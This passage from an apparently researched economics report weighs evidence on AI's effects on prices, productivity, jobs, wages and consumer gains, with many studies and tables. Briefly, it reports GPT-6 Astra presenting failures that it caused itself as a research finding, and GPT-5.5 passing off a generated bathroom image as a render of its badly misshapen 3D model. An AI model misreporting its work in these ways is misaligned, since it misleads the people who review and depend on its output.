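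### Electronic shelf labels and prices

An electronic shelf label is a small screen that shows a price. The label isn't AI, but it lets a shop change thousands of prices almost at once. Pricing software, with or without AI, could use it to change prices far more often than people with paper tickets can. Walmart had labels in 2,300 stores by August 2026 and planned to have them in all its American stores by the end of the year, according to Senate testimony by Caron (2026). Fortune's *Digital shelf labels are supposed to save shoppers money* (2026) reports that New Jersey has banned new labels for a year while it studies them.

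Caron argues that no company would spend as much as $400,000 per store on labels unless they raised its profit margin, and that shops intend to raise prices and cut jobs. But labels can raise profits without raising prices, by making price changes less expensive. Levy and colleagues found in the 1990s that changing prices cost five supermarket chains 0.7% of their sales. If labels saved half of that, a store with $40 million in annual sales would recover $400,000 in just under three years. The job cuts Caron warns of would also reduce a shop's need to raise prices to pay for the labels.

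The best evidence on prices comes from a 2025 working paper by Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray. They examined five years of prices at an American grocery chain that adopted electronic shelf labels in 2022, according to Jacobs, in *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing*. Temporary price rises were very rare before the labels arrived and stayed rare afterwards. This is reassuring about sudden price rises when demand is high, but the study covers only one chain and doesn't show whether labels gradually raise prices across the shop.

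It is also weaker evidence about the future. In McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos argues that real-time pricing is impractical partly because shops find it hard to measure how customers respond to a price. Better AI could make measuring this easier. Gizmodo reports that Walmart has patented AI-powered price changes, though Walmart's chief executive has promised not to use the labels or the company's AI shopping assistant to set prices based on a customer's personal data (Williams (2026), in *Walmart pledges digital price tags won’t personalize prices for shoppers*).

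Frequent price changes can also help customers. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* describes research on two European chains, which found that digital labels reduced waste by making it easier to mark down food close to its expiry date. When a shop sells a yoghurt at half price instead of throwing it away, both the shop and the buyer gain.

### The estimate of 200,000 grocery jobs

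In September 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, estimated that electronic shelf labels in every US supermarket could affect 44,223 to 191,633 jobs and cost workers $1.6 billion to $6.9 billion a year in wages. Grocery Gazette used the top of the range in its headline, *Digital shelf labels could put almost 200,000 grocery jobs at risk*. The grocery workers' union, UFCW, wrote of "as much as 191,000 fewer jobs" (*New AFL-CIO Tech Institute Report Finds Electronic Shelf Labels Cost Workers Billions*, 2026).

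The institute very probably reached its range by multiplying a workforce by a low and a high guess at the share of work that labels would remove. Both ends of the range imply about $36,000 in pay per job, and the higher job figure is exactly thirteen thirds of the lower one. Taking 1.5% and 6.5% of 2,948,200 workers, about the size of the American grocery workforce, gives both job figures exactly. Other pairs of percentages would work with a different starting number.

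Such an estimate measures exposure, the amount of work a technology could take over. It equals the number of jobs lost only if shops cut staff hours by the full amount. Walmart says its employees will spend the time saved restocking shelves and serving customers.

Korean restaurant owners thought that a kiosk did the work of about one employee, but the Employment Information Service found that restaurants with kiosks had only about 0.2 fewer serving workers. If shelf labels eliminated jobs in the same proportion to the work they save, between 9,000 and 38,000 jobs would be lost. The loss could be higher, because a large chain can trim a few hours from every store's weekly schedule, while a small restaurant can't cut a fifth of a waiter's job.

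Nobody seems to have measured the actual loss, though Walmart's gradual rollout makes it possible to do so. A researcher with the company's payroll records could compare the change in staff hours at stores that got digital labels early with the change at stores still using paper ones.

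## How much AI raises output in office work

Office work is easier to study than shop work because software already records much of it, including how many customer queries an employee resolves in an hour and how many changes a programmer makes to a product. Researchers can therefore measure AI's effect on a single task fairly well. It is harder to tell whether a firm whose employees work faster also produces more of what people want, and harder still to detect any effect in a country's productivity figures.

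### Customer support and coding tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less time. The gain was only slightly larger than in Singapore, where cashiers sped up their scanning by 10.9% when a machine took over payment.

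New staff gained the most. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported a 34% improvement for new and low-skilled agents and very little for experienced ones. The published version adds that the quality of less experienced agents' work also improved, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the most able agents. If so, it partly replaced training, and firms with high staff turnover would benefit most.

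The tool is very old by 2026 standards. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, describes it as based on GPT-3 and says the data begin in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A current system might handle many of the issues without an agent, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a support centre could save today.

A support centre also can't resolve more issues than its customers have, so faster work mainly reduces the hours the firm needs, as at the Singapore tills.

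Programmers have more room to expand their output, since most firms have a long list of software they want. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, which gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. Because the developers were chosen at random, the difference isn't explained by keener workers adopting the tool first, but the estimate is noisy, with a 95% interval from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained more.

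Newer models can make a large difference even to people who already use AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was small, covered only one task, and didn't test how either group would have done without AI. Still, the effect was larger than the one Cui and colleagues found from giving developers an AI tool at all.

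### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

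AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues estimated its share by difference-in-differences, comparing developers who started using AI with others whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether it came from AI (through better models or automated reviews, for example) or from something else. They therefore put the total effect of AI between 46% and 109%.

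Even the lower figure may be too high. Two stricter methods give average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect seemed to grow as people used AI more, and these methods probably understate effects that grow in this way. But developers who write more code for other reasons will also use the tools more, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

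The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

Reversals of earlier changes rose by about 40% per developer, but pull requests per developer rose by 80%, so the share of pull requests that were reversals did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about quality, though people can only reverse flaws they notice, and they were looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Together, these figures imply that the number without one roughly quadrupled, though AI reviewers covered much of the gap.

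Counting reversals also misses code that works now but is hard to change later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study of open-source projects by some of the same researchers, found that an AI coding tool sped up development briefly but caused a lasting increase in code complexity.

In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool. If a developer costs a hypothetical $12,000 a month, useful output has to rise by only about 7% to cover that expense, before counting reviewers' extra time. Early supermarket scanners, by contrast, took years to pay for themselves. If useful software increased by anything like the 46% rise in pull requests, AI coding tools are far from being a "so-so" technology.

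However, this company was an unusually good place to use them because it set no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. He and his colleagues think this difference may help explain why, in a 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers working on large projects they knew well were 19% slower with AI.

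### From written code to software people use

Developers report enormous gains from AI. Demirer, one of the researchers on the earlier trials, told MIT Sloan that he hears of people doing in minutes what used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra speed reaches a finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table shows how much their output rose after they adopted three kinds of AI tool: one that completes code as they type, one that works alongside them, and one that works alone until it finishes a task.

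| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, while releases rose only 30%. Some of the difference is inflated code, because a program with 17 times as many lines doesn't do 17 times as much. But Demirer and colleagues attribute most of it to work that people still do between stages of development, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready.

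Suppose a new feature takes a team 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, those 40 hours fall to 14 and the feature takes 74, so the team can finish about 35% more features in the same time. If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take 60 hours, and the gain would be 67%. If reviewing the extra code adds ten hours to the 74, the gain falls to 19%.

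This assumes that no amount of extra code can make up for less reviewing. In practice a team has a little flexibility. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. At that value, if AI's output becomes 10% cheaper relative to people's time, a team will use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour that people work. The company that He and colleagues studied gave much of the reviewing to AI as well, which may be why it could merge so many more changes.

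The 30% figure for releases is inexact. It covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted AI. Among users of one tool, that was 7,335 people, compared with 57,377 for commits, so the commit and release figures describe partly different groups. The averages also count every developer equally, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Less active developers gained more, so the total number of commits probably rose by much less than 180%. Each release may also contain more changes, almost twice as many if pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold.

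Another risk is that people adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unobserved. Their estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years, but they found very small effects when they used the same method on two coding tools that don't use AI, which suggests that this bias is minor.

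People don't necessarily use more software when more is released. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. People have limited time for apps, so a new one often succeeds by taking users from another. The same seems to have happened with books, as Demirer and colleagues cite a study which found that new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

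The marketplaces leave out software that firms write for their own use, such as a program that saves a warehouse an hour a day. Extra code could raise productivity the most in this kind of software.

### How fast AI is improving at whole projects

All these studies use tools that are already out of date. The Remote Labor Index better shows how quickly AI's abilities are changing. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 completed freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. They give the same brief to an AI system, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours (新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026),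 "The big ranking of AI workers").

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Better models caused only part of the rise. By July the testers were also giving each system up to 24 hours, professional design software and a second AI to criticise its work, and they let Fable 5 spend three times as much per project as its rivals. Such changes are less likely to explain the latest jump, because Anthropic's table gives only 17.9% for the previous model, Fable 5.1.

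An improvement of this size can decide whether the technology is worth using. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client avoids an average of $95 in freelancers' fees per project, which is less than the $150 limit on Fable 5's spending. At 41.3% the client avoids $248. If the AI still costs $150, that leaves $98 to pay somebody to check the work. (The calculation assumes that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.)

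AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was badly misshapen. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software to notice.

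The research group Epoch AI gets less encouraging results when it tests AI on its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the full standard on any task.

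Work that meets 65% of the criteria saves less than 65% of the time, because somebody has to find the faults. In one research task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Only someone who understood the experiment could have caught the mistake. As in the software company, faster production left skilled people with more to check.

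Fable 5.2 matched freelancers on 41% of projects but failed all of Epoch's tasks, partly because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. For example, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks also depend more than freelance projects on judgement and on knowing how the organisation works, as many office jobs do. A freelancer's brief has to include most of the information needed to do the work.

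### From one firm to a national economy

A gain in one task raises national productivity only in proportion to that task's share of paid work. Suppose AI can help with tasks that take 30% of all paid hours, and people use it for half of that work. If AI cuts the time spent on that half by 13%, as in customer support, the economy saves about 2% of its paid hours. Acemoglu adds up tasks in a similar way to forecast AI's effect on growth.

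The estimate depends heavily on which study it uses. A 46% rise in output per developer is equivalent to a 32% cut in time, which by the same calculation saves nearly 5% of hours. Demirer and colleagues' 30% figure, however, is only a sixth of their 180% figure. If the same fraction of the 2% saving reaches finished products, the economy gains about 0.3%.

Even the middle figure is not small compared with earlier automation. If labour is 60% of costs, saving 2% of hours raises total factor productivity by about 1.2%, before subtracting the cost of the AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised American total factor productivity by 3% in the 36 years to 2016. The 0.3% figure, by contrast, would be so-so.

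National productivity figures can't easily show which of these is right. He and colleagues knew when each developer started using AI but couldn't tell whether it raised the company's output by 46% or by 109%. National statistics don't record when workers start using AI. If output per hour grows faster, AI is one possible reason, but firms may also have bought other equipment or cut hours in a weak economy. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't would help, but the heaviest users include software firms, whose productivity might have grown quickly anyway.

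Managers' opinions are an unreliable measure of how much AI raises output, just as Korean restaurant owners' opinions of their kiosks were a poor guide to how many staff the kiosks replaced. Managers who see AI write code in minutes could overrate it, because the reviewing and rework happen later, often in another team.

National figures can also miss a gain that is still to come. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Supermarkets likewise waited years for the main benefits of scanners. AI may follow the same course, but the tools are changing much faster than scanners did. A firm that reorganised around Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 had planned for a model that could match freelancers on about one project in six. By November, a newer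 model could match them on two in five.

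## Who has gained and lost from AI so far

When AI lets staff finish the same work in fewer hours, their employer can take on more work, lay people off or leave jobs unfilled. American employment records show no widespread layoffs from AI, but they show that since 2022 firms have hired fewer young people for the kinds of office work AI can help with most.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, which here means how much of the work a language model could speed up.

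Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

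The 19% measures the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost work. Someone who can't get an exposed job may take a less exposed one, and the comparison counts that move twice because it lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of young people's employment in November 2022, and young people's total employment in the sample fell by 1.9%. Suppose AI caused the whole gap. If everyone it kept out of an exposed job found another job at these firms, exposed jobs would employ about 9% fewer young people than without AI, and young people's total employment would be no lower. If none of them did, total employment would be about 11% lower.

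The decline came from reduced hiring. Fewer people left their jobs after 2022, and among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The people who lost out were therefore mostly those firms never hired, as at the unionised supermarket chain with self-checkout.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people in each occupation have its model Claude do a task for them, and how often they work through the task with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in having Claude do tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for the youngest workers. Working through tasks with Claude had no clear link with their employment, and was associated with about 2% higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49. High interest rates don't easily explain this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence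 that AI contributed to the decline.

### Rival explanations for the fall in hiring

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen adjust for some of these factors, and the table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds at firms in the data since 2018, and the intervals come from the study's standard errors.

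| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Only the adjustment for education changes the result much, and economists can reasonably disagree about whether to make it. Graduates do most of the exposed work. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the adjustment is right and the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. In occupations with few graduates, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed ones, which is evidence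 that education isn't the whole explanation. The gap in those occupations extended to workers up to the age of 30.

The end of the pandemic boom can't fully explain the decline either. Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020, but by November 2022 young people's employment in them, relative to other jobs, had returned to about its 2018–2019 level. It then kept falling for more than three years.

A bigger worry is that the decline looks much smaller outside ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only −2.2 (interval −5.5 to +1.1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The ADP sample has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

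The same comparison suggests that around 70% of the ADP gap had opened by 2024, before AI systems could finish many projects on their own. Either chatbots alone were enough to change hiring, or firms hired less because they expected better tools, or something else was reducing demand for young office workers.

Official employment records do show a substantial decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau compared industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. AI is unlikely to explain the start of the decline, because hiring fell almost immediately after the release, when few firms could have reorganised their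 work around a chatbot.

Something similar happened in earlier downturns. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure ratings to older employment records. They calculated how much employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries, and how much further it fell for young workers than for older ones. The extra fall for young workers was 16% in the recent period, compared with 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession, both of which came before generative AI chatbots.

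In both earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but in the recent decline their employment has not clearly fallen. This could be because AI is replacing beginners, or because cautious employers are keeping their staff and not recruiting. Meng and Chen also found a 12% relative decline in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, but the decline shrank to 2% when they gave small groups of workers as much weight as large ones.

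There is fairly strong evidence that young people are finding it harder to get these jobs. AI could explain anything from a small part of this difficulty to most of it. Either way, the effect on the whole labour market has been small. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in the Dallas Federal Reserve study *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight.

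### Danish workers who use chatbots

ADP's records don't show who uses AI, but a Danish survey does. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links the survey's answers about chatbots to government records of each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. They worked in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release, until December 2024.

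Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar colleagues where the employer encouraged chatbots and about 4% more where it did not, but these gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. After its release, users' pay, hours and hourly wages changed much as everyone else's did, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction.

Even people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day saw no extra pay. They may have overestimated the time saved, but an hour is about an eighth of a working day, so if their estimates are accurate, hardly any of the gain reached wages. Most of it probably went to employers, since 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work. Some may have gone to the workers as easier or more interesting days, as with the Singapore cashiers who no longer took payment.

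Chatbots have created some new tasks, such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on a new task, compared with about 8% of other users. Pay did not rise for the workers who took on new tasks either.

The clearest gain went to people who changed occupation. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more in a new occupation than non-users, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. Earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Even if chatbots caused all the extra moves and all the extra pay, they would raise users' average earnings by only about 0.5%, which is too little to detect in the main comparison. Changing occupation may also have led people to use chatbots, because they may find them more useful while learning a new job.

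Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This counts against the view that AI caused the decline, because the firms that use AI most should have cut back most. AI could still be the cause, since firms without chatbots may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or because their clients began using AI instead of paying them. Meng and Chen also cite an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower hiring of junior staff at firms that adopted AI. But that study identified adopters from the skills in their job advertisements, which may be a poor measure of who uses a chatbot.

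The Danish records are strong evidence that chatbots barely changed average pay and hours in 2023 and 2024, but they end too early to measure the effects of the newest systems, the AI agents of 2026.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main finding, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict.

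These are mostly jobs that employers didn't create or fill. White-collar employment itself has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job ads aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the whole economy.

The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual white-collar employment and a trend line, so it depends heavily on the trend assumed. Assuming that growth would have slowed by just 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019 shrinks the gap by about 470,000, nearly a third. The method also doesn't identify what caused the gap, and the report suggests that higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic's heavy hiring may explain part of it. The report's figures add to the evidence of weak hiring in office work,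 but they can't show how many of the missing jobs AI removed.

### Whether AI has lowered pay

The ADP records show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, for young or older workers. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which can be a large part of income in well-paid exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, though the difference was small compared with the gap in employment.

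Edlich and Slok (2026) reach a much gloomier conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report by the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, with no effect on employment. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the decline appears to be in the level of pay, not just its growth rate.

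These results are hard to reconcile with the other pay data. The reported effect is largest for the lowest earners, with a 24.3% decline in real pay for service workers. A loss that large within about two years should be obvious in other wage data. If restaurants and warehouses raised pay after the pandemic because they were short of staff, office jobs would fall behind in this comparison even if AI had no effect.

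The Danish study compares AI users with their own colleagues, so it would not detect a pay cut that affected everyone in an occupation. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%. A large pay cut from AI across these occupations therefore looks unlikely, at least by the end of 2024.

### What AI tools are worth to their users

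People can gain from a free chatbot without anyone's income rising. To estimate that gain, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refused each amount shows how the value of the tools varies between users. Nearly 1,500 people answered in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026.

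| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that consumer surplus from generative AI, the value people get beyond what they pay, had reached $183 billion by July 2026. More people were using the tools, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

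The median user values AI at less than a tenth of the average. About 12% of people turned down even $500, and counting each of them at $500 accounts for about half of the average. So the gains to customers are concentrated too, though among heavy users rather than the rich. Frequent users valued AI far more than people who rarely used it, while income made little difference and college education no clear difference. The median is about $138 a year, somewhat more than the $87 that a household with three drivers saved when rural Oregon allowed self-service petrol.

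The total could be much too high or much too low. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and someone who refuses a hypothetical $500 might accept real money. But the total excludes any value above the $500 cap and everyone over 64.

Nearly half the users used AI for work, and part of its value to them may not be a gain to society as a whole. An employee may refuse to give up AI mainly because colleagues who kept it would look more productive. Each employee then values AI highly, but none would fall behind if they all gave it up together.

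### Prices and profits at firms that use AI

None of these studies measured whether firms that use AI charge their customers less. By the same reasoning as for kiosks, price cuts are more likely where AI lowers the cost of serving one more customer. A support centre needs more agents when it has more customers, so an assistant that cuts the time per query by 13% lowers the cost of serving each additional one. The cost of writing a program doesn't depend on how many people use it, so cheaper code gives its owner less immediate reason to cut the price, though it may attract competitors who charge less.

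Firms that use AI may be earning more, but the evidence is thin. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed their employment or total pay by the end of 2024, compared with other workplaces. These workplaces therefore had no clear saving on labour to keep or pass on, so any extra profit had to come from more or better output. The researchers couldn't check for extra profit because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

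Experiments at an online retailer found that AI can raise sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) estimates that four successful uses, including marketing messages and a chatbot that answers questions before a purchase, together raised annual sales by up to $5.18 per consumer. That figure uses the most favourable estimates for two of the four and assumes that the effects last. If the retailer keeps a hypothetical 25% of sales after paying for the goods, it gains at most $1.30 per consumer, before the cost of the AI. As with restaurant tablets, some of the extra sales may have come at competitors' expense.

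The asset manager Janus Henderson had an AI model read recent earnings reports from 109 listed companies, and found that 69% disclosed some improvement in margins from higher productivity and AI-related savings. This is the broadest figure on margins, but it is weak evidence because companies like to tell shareholders that their AI spending has paid off, any improvement counts however small, and there is no comparison with companies that don't use AI. Edlich and Slok estimate effects on pay and employment, not profits, so their suggestion that firms are profiting by holding down pay is an inference from wages.

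### AI suppliers and their shareholders

Consumers look like the main winners when their gains are compared with suppliers' revenue. Collis, who helped run the surveys, calculated in a presentation that Americans gained $97 billion from AI tools in 2024, while the tools earned about $7 billion in US revenue. By that count, consumers received 93% of the gains. The later study compares its $172 billion with $14.2 billion of supplier revenue worldwide.

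That comparison is unreliable. The $14.2 billion is a forecast for 2025 that the research firm Gartner made that July, and according to the study it covers only consumers. Business customers can spend far more. At the $856 a month per developer that the software company spent on its main AI tool, supplying 800 developers would cost over $8 million a year, as much as 34,000 people would pay for a $20 monthly plan. Counting business revenue would raise the suppliers' share, but a fair comparison would then also have to count business customers' gains.

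Suppliers gain only what is left of their revenue after they pay for chips, electricity, staff and the training of new models. In the March 2026 survey, about a quarter of users had a paid subscription. If each subscription brings in $20 a month, American users pay about $7 billion a year, or roughly $5 a month per user, counting free users. If a supplier spends more than it earns from users and advertisers, its investors are paying for part of the $172 billion that users gain, and they may stop if profits never come.

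Chip makers earn money from AI more directly, because developers and data centres pay for chips whether or not the AI makes a profit. But most of that revenue is a cost to other firms in the industry, so adding it to AI developers' revenue would count much of the same money twice. Chip makers' profits also depend on AI companies continuing to buy chips, and those companies can't rely on borrowed money or new investment indefinitely to do so.

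AI shares fell in autumn 2026. A share price reflects what buyers think a company will earn in future, so it can fall even if profits don't. Suppose one investor buys a share at $100 and sells it to another at $180, and the price then drops to $150. The first investor keeps an $80 gain, while the second has lost $30 on paper, although the share is still worth 50% more than at the start.

The reason for a fall in AI companies' share prices also affects who loses. If investors decide that AI will be less useful than they thought, customers can expect to benefit less too. If investors instead decide that competition will force AI companies to cut prices, much of what shareholders lose will go to customers.

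| Group | Measured gain or loss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans in exposed jobs | Employment 19% below the pace of other jobs at ADP firms by June 2026, with a much smaller gap in one national survey to 2024 | Fairly strong that hiring fell, weak on how much AI caused |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No comparable fall in employment | Moderate |
| Danish chatbot users | Average effect on pay and hours no larger than 2% | Strong for 2023–2024 |
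| American white-collar workers as a whole | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the earlier trend | Weak as a measure of AI's effect |
| People who use AI tools | $172 billion a year in the United States in March 2026, with a median of $11 a month | Moderate that the gain is large, weak on its size |
| Customers of firms that use AI | Change in prices not measured | None |
| Firms that use AI | Up to $5.18 a year in extra sales per consumer at one retailer, and some margin gain at 69% of 109 companies | Moderate for the retailer's sales, weak for profits |
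| AI developers | $14.2 billion of consumer revenue forecast for 2025, profit not measured | Weak |
| Chip makers | Profit from AI not measured | None |
| Shareholders | Lower share prices in autumn 2026 | Clear that market value fell, but realised gains and losses not measured |

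## What the cases share and how far they predict AI

The machines in shops and restaurants had such different results that they can't all predict the same thing about AI.

| Case | Jobs | Hours | Wages | Prices | Productivity | Unpaid customer work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kiosks, South Korea | About 0.2 fewer serving workers per restaurant | About 2 more a week for remaining staff | Part-timers' monthly pay 14% lower, cause unclear | Not measured | Small gain | Ordering and paying | Weak to moderate |
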